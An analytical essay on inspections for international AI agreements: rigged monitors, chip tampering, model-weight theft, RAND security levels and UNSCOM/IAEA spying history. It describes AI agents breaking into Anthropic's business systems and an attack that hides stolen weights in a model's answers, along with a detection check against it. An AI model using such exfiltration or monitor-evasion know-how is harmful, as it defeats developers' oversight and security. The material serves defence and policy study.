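Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes three home. If the host rigs two, it can cheat successfully only if the inspector uses one of them for the visit and leaves the other in storage. The chance of this is 2/10 × 6/9, or about 13%, and rigging more or fewer copies doesn't improve the host's odds. The inspector also has a 53% chance of taking home at least one rigged copy, which would expose the host.

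These odds assume that dismantling always reveals the rigging. If it never did, the host could rig all ten copies and succeed every time. Random choice doesn't protect the host either if every copy contains the same compromised processor. The buyers can reduce that risk by purchasing ordinary parts without telling the maker what they are for, so the maker doesn't know which batch to tamper with.

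With a permanent monitor, both sides also have to check each software update. They could agree never to update the monitor, but then they couldn't fix security flaws found later.

Some hosts may prefer to ban inspectors' electronics. Inspectors would arrive with paper and pencils, and the host would lend them any cameras or meters they needed. This almost removes the certification problem and works well for counting racks or comparing serial numbers with an inventory. It makes authentication harder when inspectors need to measure power or network traffic, because a host that falsifies its logs could also lend out a meter that gives false readings. The host could address this concern by offering a batch of identical meters and letting the inspector take some home to examine.

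### Can anyone find a hidden change in a chip?

An expert can inspect a casing, a cable or a simple circuit board fairly thoroughly. A modern processor is harder to inspect because it has billions of transistors, too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and taking the processor apart to examine them generally destroys it. The parties can therefore examine sample chips in depth, but not the chips they will use.

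In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the ways someone could tamper with a chip, from design to manufacture, and the available countermeasures. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most damage if tampered with. They think neutral bodies could do some of the checking.

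Cankaya and colleagues cite this survey to show that it is hard to establish a chip that both sides trust. The dangers they list include malicious circuits in designs bought from other companies and the replacement of a whole piece of silicon inside the chip's package. An attacker could also change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is installed.

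Researchers have studied how to hide malicious circuits in chips, and how to detect them, for more than a decade. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which covers hiding such circuits in the standard building blocks of chips, cites 2013 work on stealthy dopant changes and 2014 work on reverse-engineering them. Comparing a scan of the finished chip with its design files would be a useful check, but Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved research problem, so inspectors can't yet treat it as routine.

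One response is to use simpler electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an analog device for checking nuclear warheads, which distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. The paper notes that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips by physical means, and argues that simpler equipment is easier to certify and authenticate. A similar approach seems promising for power sensors. It would be much harder for a network monitor, which must handle enormous amounts of data, although Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which there is no processor that both sides must trust.

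Hosts may also be able to tolerate some uncertainty about a chip if they control everything around it. A hidden circuit in a monitor can't leak much if the monitor sits in a shielded box and the host sees everything that leaves through its only cable. But a rigged monitor in a shielded box still gives the inspector false readings, so the inspector needs a second measurement from a different source, such as a satellite estimate of the site's cooling. Imperfect chip inspection may therefore be a bigger obstacle to authentication than to certification.

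### What attackers can do without inspections

In colocation, several companies, sometimes rivals, rent racks in the same data center and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space under the same roof, where an attacker could walk in and plant a spying device or alter hardware. They compare this with a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. American officials shut down the facility in 2024 because they feared surveillance. In a shared data center, an escorted inspector might add little to the risk that a tenant with a key already creates. If a developer's cluster fills its own guarded building, the existing risk is lower, so the comparison is less reassuring.

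Vendors can expose a developer's systems without visiting its facilities. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders used information from a data breach to help them gain access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. The article traces the problem to Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and then to LiteLLM, one of Mercor's suppliers, which had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another company. Even a developer that checks its own suppliers carefully can be vulnerable through companies it doesn't know about.

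The clearest recent example is an intrusion by Cathedral, a security startup then only a few months old, which was testing Anthropic's systems under a program that invites outsiders to find and report weaknesses. In October 2026, Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

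Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Washington Post's reporting, says Anthropic also reported that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours Cathedral says the break-in took do not include those failed attempts.

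The two companies also disagree about what the test showed. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the program's rules, and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft for The Washington Post, thought the findings were significant. He said connecting outside software is a problem for companies everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

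Neither account suggests that Cathedral needed inside knowledge from an inspection. The information it found would also help a spy recruit staff, since a list of salaries could show which employees might want money. Inspectors who pick up similar information in interviews would therefore add less risk than it first seems. Insiders are also already a danger. 凤凰网 reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee that same month, accused of installing a recording device in an executive meeting room.

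Rival states have AI agents too. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. As such attacks become easier to carry out, the baseline risk rises for any system that agents can reach over the internet.

Inspections can increase risk proportionally more in systems that few outsiders connect to. Suppose that 200 vendors connect to a developer's business systems, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 18%. An inspection body with a 1% chance would raise it to about 19%. If only five such vendors connect to an isolated training cluster, the chance of an intrusion there is about 0.5%, and the same inspection body would triple it to about 1.5%.

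The vendor figures are invented, but they show why the Cathedral intrusion is weak evidence about the risk of monitoring a training cluster. The intrusion shows that the baseline risk is high for business systems, but the most useful monitors would probably go where that risk is much lower. Whether an intruder who got that far could remove the weights is a separate question. A host can limit the added risk by giving inspectors paper summaries or separate sensors instead of accounts on its own network, and by keeping inspection equipment off the network that controls the cooling.

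An inspection agreement would also have to settle in advance when the host may disconnect an inspector's monitor. Anthropic says it cut off Cathedral's access on the day its monitoring flagged the activity, and disabled the vendors' software until they confirmed they had fixed it. A host that suspected an inspector's monitor would also want to disconnect it, but so would a host about to cheat. The agreement could let the host disconnect a suspicious monitor immediately, as long as it told the inspector at once and either stopped the cluster or left a second, independent monitor running. Without such a rule, an honest host would have to choose between looking guilty and leaving a possible intruder connected.

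## Could inspections lead to the theft of model weights?

An attacker who gets into a training cluster through an inspector's monitor still has to find the weights and get them out of the building. This is difficult if the host has planned for it, because the weights of a frontier model fill a very large file and most inspections don't need access to it. The few compliance checks that do need the weights add much more risk.

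### Where the weights are

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, each usually holding only part of the model. Because training jobs often fail, the cluster also regularly saves a complete copy to storage. Once the model is finished, the host copies it to every group of chips that answers users' requests, so a popular model exists in many places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, use by its own staff, service to the public, and installations that another organization runs on its own machines.

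Copies of model weights are hardest to control once they are outside the company. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders. A host should therefore be very reluctant to give an inspector a copy, even if it trusts the inspector.

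Most compliance checks don't require one:

| Check | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and matching serial numbers | No |
| Reading power meters and job logs | No |
| Sending a model questions | The model has to run, but the inspector never holds the weights |
| Testing a model's inner workings | Yes |
| Re-running part of a training job | Yes, along with the code and data |

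To re-run part of a training job, the inspector starts from one of the host's saved copies of the model, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the copy the host saved afterwards. Whoever does this has all of the model's weights, even if the model is not fully trained.

Sending questions to a model is much safer, but the inspector can't tell whether the model that answers is the one the host uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running such tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. The paper warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. The two sides could also test the model in a trusted cluster, a small facility they secure together.

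### How long does it take to copy a model?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Dividing by the speed of a connection gives the time a thief would need to copy it:

| Connection speed | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
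| 1 kilobit per second | about 250 years |

A larger model would take longer to transfer, and a thief willing to lose some quality could halve the time by storing each weight in half a byte. Neither factor changes the result much, because the fastest connection in the table is a hundred million times faster than the slowest.

To slow a theft, a host can set egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains, a theft that takes minutes is over before anyone can react. If it takes days or weeks, the security team has time to notice and step in. If it takes many months, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

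A permanent data link could leak far more than an hour's visit at the same connection speed. At one megabit per second, a visitor could send out 450 megabytes in an hour, which is less than 0.05% of the model, while a permanent link could carry almost four complete copies a year. A visitor could also try to carry the weights out, since a memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte. But the visitor would have to connect the card to a machine that holds the weights, and the host can prevent that with escorts, searches and blocked ports. An escort can't watch a cable for a year, so the host has to make the link itself slow. The inspector loses little from this, because a power sensor can send its readings at one kilobit per second.

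Egress limits work less well for a service with many users. A host that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day needs about 93 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that connection could steal the whole model in a day. The experts RAND consulted were sharply divided between those who thought such limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, and those who thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Each view could be right for different clusters. A training cluster has little reason to send out large amounts of data until the model is finished, when the host can open a faster route that several people have to approve.

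A slow link doesn't protect small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key would take only about a quarter of a second to send at one kilobit per second. RAND notes that many experts think it is infeasible to leak all of a model's weights through stray signals such as heat, sound or radio waves, but that an attacker could obtain a key this way and use it to decrypt the weights. A host that installs an inspector's sensor near its machines therefore has to consider both what the sensor could pick up and how fast it can transmit.

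Slow connections can also help inspectors check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything outside the group. The chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which depends on fast links. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and the slow outside links would also slow the theft of model weights. The rival also has a reason to want the weights to stay in place, since it can't monitor a copy that runs elsewhere.

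### RAND's security levels

Developers and governments often describe the protection of weights in terms of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and elsewhere, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
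2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't choose a particular target.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
4. Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
5. Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND places egress limits at level 4 and wants the hardware to enforce them, because an attacker at that level may control the software. At level 5, the host keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers, and supervises everyone who goes near them. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach level 5 yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

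*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, says that security at frontier AI companies is broadly equivalent to level 3. This is one estimate, not an audit result, and the companies' own policies can't confirm it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that model weight security is a common component, but a policy can set a goal that the company has not reached. The article also cites the April 2026 breach in which outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos. Accessing a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but the breach suggests that the level 3 estimate is not too harsh.

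If the estimate is right, a rival state that made a serious effort would have a good chance of stealing the weights even without an inspection. An inspection can't add much to a risk that is already so high, though it could still make the theft cheaper and easier to hide. But if the host had reached level 5, an inspector's data link might be the only permanent connection between the weights and the outside world.

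### Which kinds of theft would an inspection make easier?

RAND sorted its 38 methods into nine categories. It did not rate the effect of inspections, but the categories are useful for estimating it:

| Category of attack | Likely effect of an inspection |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Worse if inspectors connect equipment to the network, otherwise unchanged |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | Worse if inspectors get accounts, otherwise unchanged |
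| Breaking the access control system | Mostly unchanged |
| Going around the main defenses, for example through a poorly protected copy | Could improve |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers | Worse if inspectors can question the model without limits, otherwise unchanged |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | Worse, especially if sensors stay on site |
| Physical access | Somewhat worse, unless the host tightens its guarding |
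| Supply chain attacks | Worse if monitors come from outside, but joint checks could expose other tampered hardware |
| Bribing, blackmailing or planting people | Worse if inspectors meet staff |

An escorted visit to count chips, without electronics or interviews, would slightly increase only the physical access risk in the table. A permanent monitor with a remote account would increase most of the risks listed.

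If inspections improve security, it will probably be by helping the host find forgotten copies of a model. RAND warns that thieves can still steal a model from a host with excellent security if a less secure copy exists somewhere, and it considers it critical, from security level 2 upward, to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems. A rival that wants to know where a model runs would push the host to list where its copies are.

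Inspections may improve security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They outlined a similar system for AI developers, with audits, in-person inspections, and government teams that try to break in. They expect it to provide more security than voluntary alternatives, at a higher cost to the companies.

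Inspectors from the host's own government would want the host to fix any weakness they found. A rival's inspector who noticed a poorly protected copy of the weights might tell an intelligence service instead of the host. A host would therefore do better to have its own government inspect first, and to admit the rival only after fixing any weaknesses found.

### Can a host detect weights hidden in a model's answers?

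A busy service can't simply cap its output, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for another way to detect theft. They imagined an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and reassembles the model.

Their defense relies on a model's answers being more predictable than they look. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. The host records every question, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server then picks some answers at random, runs the same model on them with the same seeds, and checks whether the model would have chosen those tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the server can process the whole text at once.

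The match is not perfect even when nobody is cheating, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide all the stolen data in those choices.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest model, an attacker who stayed undetected could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry stolen data, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. If a host sends out about a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model could take a day without the check but would take more than 200 days with it. The real slowdown could be greater, because the calculation assumes that the attacker makes perfect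 use of the capacity that escapes detection.

The false alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 10<sup>-2</sup> (1%) and the list of contributions gives it as 10<sup>-2</sup>% (0.01%). If the rate applies to each token, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Either way, a security team would have to combine many weak signals, and the study leaves open how.

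The method also depends on several demanding assumptions:

- The attacker has not taken over the checking server or altered the records.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker has no other way out, such as a stolen disk or a hidden signal in the timing of the answers.

The tests also used models far smaller than a trillion parameters and did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find unusual prompts that leave more leeway, and that the method detects theft but doesn't prevent it. They present it as one layer of a larger defense, which could help a developer move from level 3 to level 4.

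The study is encouraging for inspections because inspectors could use the same records when they re-run a sample of the host's declared work. But the checking server needs its own copy of the weights. If the rival had any control over that server, a measure meant to protect the model would have created a new place to steal it from.

### Are inspectors more dangerous than employees?

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how many people a developer can safely allow to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical. If a developer had limited access to 30 people, giving ten inspectors the same access would increase the number by a third, and those inspectors might work for the government that most wants the weights. Inspectors who only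 count chips wouldn't need access to the weights, so they wouldn't add to the number.

The case of an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 shows how much access an ordinary employee has. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on September 30 the company found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. A camera that OpenAI installed after finding the recorder then showed him checking behind the television.

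The engineer, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and child's one-way tickets out of the United States, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, the service member is his wife's brother-in-law and she left because of a visa problem. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge refused him bail as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. None of this proves that he worked for a government, and ABC News notes that the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted the recordings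 for.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer accused of planting a recording device had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosted discussions of research, product plans and dealings with governments. If the charge is true, he was targeting conversations, and egress limits on the weights would not have protected them.

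An inspector who visits for a day under escort has far fewer opportunities to steal weights than someone who has worked in the building for 15 months. But inspectors can arrange their visits in advance and ask for particular rooms, and a host may be reluctant to search them for diplomatic reasons. RAND already recommends at level 3 that developers routinely sweep their premises for unauthorized devices. Sweeping after every inspection would address much of the added risk, and might also find devices left by employees.

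### Are weights still worth stealing?

Some people may think that a host should worry less about its weights than about its training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned the latest methods could keep using them to build new models, whereas a stolen model stays as it is. Methods are also much harder to contain than weights, because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The paper recommends dividing the information so that few employees know all of it.

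A criminal group that could never afford to train a frontier model would gain more from stealing the weights than from stealing the methods used to build it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the weights can reveal some of the methods.

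Inspections could also expose a host's research methods, which is a different danger from the theft of weights. An inspector who interviews researchers for an afternoon may learn more of value than one who spends a week counting chips beside the machines that hold the weights. Hosts that concentrate on guarding the weights could easily make the mistake of supervising the chip count more closely than the interviews.

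Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a thief who steals a closed model gains only its advantage over the best open one. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate a closed model's answers, and this requires only the access that customers have.

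These alternatives reduce the harm from losing a model that is already on sale much more than the harm from losing an unreleased one, because outsiders can neither download an unreleased model nor collect its answers. Unreleased models are also what a rival most wants to know about when a host says it is holding back. A host could freely offer chip counts and slow power sensors for a cluster that trains such models, but it would have good reason to refuse any check that requires a copy of the weights unless both sides control the place where the check happens.

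## Have arms inspections been used for spying before?

Nobody has yet inspected a frontier AI cluster on behalf of a rival state, so the best evidence of what inspectors do with their access comes from weapons inspections. The United States used the UN Special Commission in Iraq (UNSCOM) to gather intelligence for its own purposes. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of passing secrets to Israel, but has not proved it. American and Soviet inspectors worked directly for rival governments, yet they visited each other's missile sites for years without any known scandal on the scale of UNSCOM's.

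### How UNSCOM came to eavesdrop on Iraq

The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. Iraq, which had just lost the war, could not inspect anyone in return. National governments lent and paid for almost all of the inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that later replaced UNSCOM. There were more than 7,000 inspectors over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999).

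UNSCOM had no intelligence section of its own, so it relied on governments for help. Time reported in January 1999 that the United States had lent it a U-2 spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and that dozens of other countries had also contributed.

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and explained how Iraq hid its weapons programs. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization hid the programs and also protected Saddam. Inspectors who listened in on these units to find weapons would therefore also learn who guarded him and how.

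UNSCOM inspectors eavesdropped on conversations in Iraq. According to Time, the American inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks. British analysts found 99% of the recorded conversations useless. In March 1998 an American military intelligence operative entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team, and automatic devices hidden in ordinary objects replaced the backpacks. The devices sent what they picked up by satellite to the National Security Agency's headquarters in Maryland.

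Weiner reports that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the new system. Although UNSCOM had asked for the eavesdropping, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only the messages that bore on disarmament, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

### What is proved about UNSCOM and what is not

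American officials confirmed in January 1999 that the United States had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost guards on and off for nearly three years. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called the extra intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission and denied that collecting it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. The officials also argued that UN resolutions asked governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. That argument is a good defense of giving intelligence to UNSCOM, but a weaker defense of the United States keeping intelligence for itself.

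A separate operation looks worse for the United States, though there is less evidence for it. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. On March 2, 1999, The Washington Post reported that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and that the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

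The Post relied on unnamed American officials. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, and Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. If the report is right, the people who installed and maintained a monitor turned it into a spying device, deceiving both the inspection body and the host. An AI host would face the same danger from a network monitor serviced by a rival's technicians.

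In 2002 Ekeus publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the arms inspection teams. BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) reports that he said the United States had tried to learn how Iraq's security services were organized and where Saddam was. Ekeus had little reason to discredit an organization he had led, and his account matches what unnamed sources had told Lynch for *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999).

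Ritter made a more serious charge, which remains unproved. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* describes his claim that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during an attempted coup in June 1996, and that they might have organized it. A White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to help change the regime. Twenty years later, Coe and Vaynman say only that the CIA "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters.

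### Did the inspections help choose targets?

Iraq banned UNSCOM's inspections on August 5, 1998, and its monitoring on October 31. The inspectors left Baghdad just before December 16, when the United States and Britain began a 70-hour bombing campaign called Desert Fox. Its official purpose was to weaken Iraq's ability to produce banned weapons and threaten its neighbors.

The 1998 target list suggests a broader purpose. William Arkin, a defense analyst writing in The Washington Post in January 1999, counted 100 targets. Only 13 had to do with chemical weapons, biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 35 were air defenses, three were Republican Guard bases in the south, and 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units. Installations connected with Saddam's protection made up a fifth of the list, whereas the United States had bombed only two such installations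 in 1991.

Arkin, who had spoken to almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning, wrote that UNSCOM's folders on particular buildings became the basis for the pilots' targeting folders. At missile plants, UNSCOM had also cataloged equipment that Iraq could not replace.

Officials conceded to Time that the listening devices had recorded information that could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets, but one said it "helped us only moderately" because the United States was already watching Iraq closely by other means.

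The two accounts are compatible. The United States would have bombed Iraq even without UNSCOM, and it had already bombed the Radwaniyah palace complex in 1991. But a satellite picture of Radwaniyah shows only a group of buildings, while the 1998 list named the battalion in each barracks. Inspections seem to have taught the United States a lot about what facilities were used for, though little about where they were. What a facility is used for is also the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about data centers.

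### How the United States misread Iraq's refusals

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its banned programs and had no banned weapons left, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits were to palaces, security offices and similar sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

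Senior American officials saw Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested they might also reflect fear for the regime. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) similarly describes American analysts who came to assume that Iraq deceived inspectors because it had something to hide.

The mistake was understandable because Iraq had concealed most of its biological program until 1995. It had also destroyed weapons and records without witnesses, so it could no longer prove the weapons were gone, and it planned to restart its programs once the UN lifted sanctions. UNMOVIC observes that asking a country to prove it has nothing can lead to endless inspections.

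A refused visit is weaker evidence of hidden weapons when an innocent host would also have reason to refuse. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of hidden weapons is 50%, and that a guilty host would refuse a visit 90% of the time. If an innocent host would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 90%. But if an innocent host would refuse 60% of the time because it keeps other secrets in the same building, a refusal raises the chance only to 60%. American officials reasoned as if Iraq were in the first situation when it was closer to the second. A developer that runs military work on the same chips as its declared training would also be in the second situation.

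The misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away. The newspaper reports of spying can't have caused the break in inspections, since Iraq had shut the inspectors out months earlier. But Iraq had been complaining for years that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence, and had at one point banned American inspectors.

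### The rules that replaced UNSCOM's

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible. UNMOVIC, which began work a year later, put its staff on UN contracts. Its chairman, Hans Blix, said in *Anticipating Inspections*, an Arms Control Today interview, that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in return, and that a single official would receive what they sent. If he found inspectors who also worked for another agency, he said, "I will throw them out".

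Under these rules, a government doesn't control an inspector's salary or reports, but the inspector may still be loyal to it. Blix also expected to have to tell intelligence agencies what UNMOVIC was interested in, and even a question reveals something about what inspectors have found. UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council, whereas the IAEA promises confidentiality in its agreements with the countries it inspects.

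### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Blix had used the same approach to intelligence at the IAEA, which he ran until 1997. It has not spared the agency from accusations of spying. The IAEA says that its inspectors last verified Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, a few days before Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. On June 22 the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian politicians then made several accusations:

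- Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, the vice speaker of parliament, said that Iran had found sensitive data about its facilities in documents obtained from Israel, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025).
- An adviser to the speaker said that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported the claim.
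- Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament's security committee, said that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025).

Iran International reports that when parliament passed a law in late June suspending cooperation with the agency, it also accused the agency of supplying intelligence for the attacks. None of these reports describes evidence that an outsider could check.

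In official letters to Grossi during the war, Iran accused him of inaction and complicity because he did not condemn the attacks. The four letters, in IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), do not mention leaked inspection data. This omission counts only somewhat against the accusation that data was leaked, because the last letter is dated six days before Haji Babaei spoke of the Israeli documents.

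After former Iranian foreign minister Javad Zarif said that Israel had used an IAEA report as a pretext for attack, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called it "absolutely absurd" to suggest that such a report could enable one (The National, 2025). He later described the claim that the IAEA had given Israel information as "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post.

Zarif's complaint is separate from the accusation of spying. The IAEA's board censured Iran the day before Israel attacked, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. Even if an inspection body leaks no secrets, a rival can use its published findings to justify bombing. An AI host that admits inspectors runs the same risk if they report that it has broken a limit, or that they can't tell whether it has.

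Grossi may also be right that his agency gave Israel nothing, but still be unable to rule out theft. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly sensitive IAEA documents years earlier. If Iran could obtain them, Israel might have too. That is a reason to worry about the agency's security, but it is not evidence that Israel stole anything.

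It is also unclear whether Israel needed the IAEA's help. Nabavian asked how the outside world had learned about Natanz. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site publicly in 2002, before IAEA inspectors had visited it, and American, British and French leaders announced Fordow's existence in 2009. Israel also had agents in Iran, who stole a large part of its nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The risk that Iran's nuclear secrets would be exposed was therefore very high even without inspections.

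Inspectors could still have known things that satellites and the stolen archive did not show, such as the current layout of the underground halls and the exact location of the enriched uranium. Nobody has shown publicly that the attackers used such information. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026, but this proves little because Iran could have moved it after the inspectors' last visit.

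### What happened to inspections in Iran

The accusations, though unproved, have had serious effects. Iran expelled the inspectors in July 2025 and has not let any return to the bombed sites. Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the 2026 war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States and Iran signed an interim deal that June, but within days they disagreed about what it meant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that they would have to wait for a final deal.

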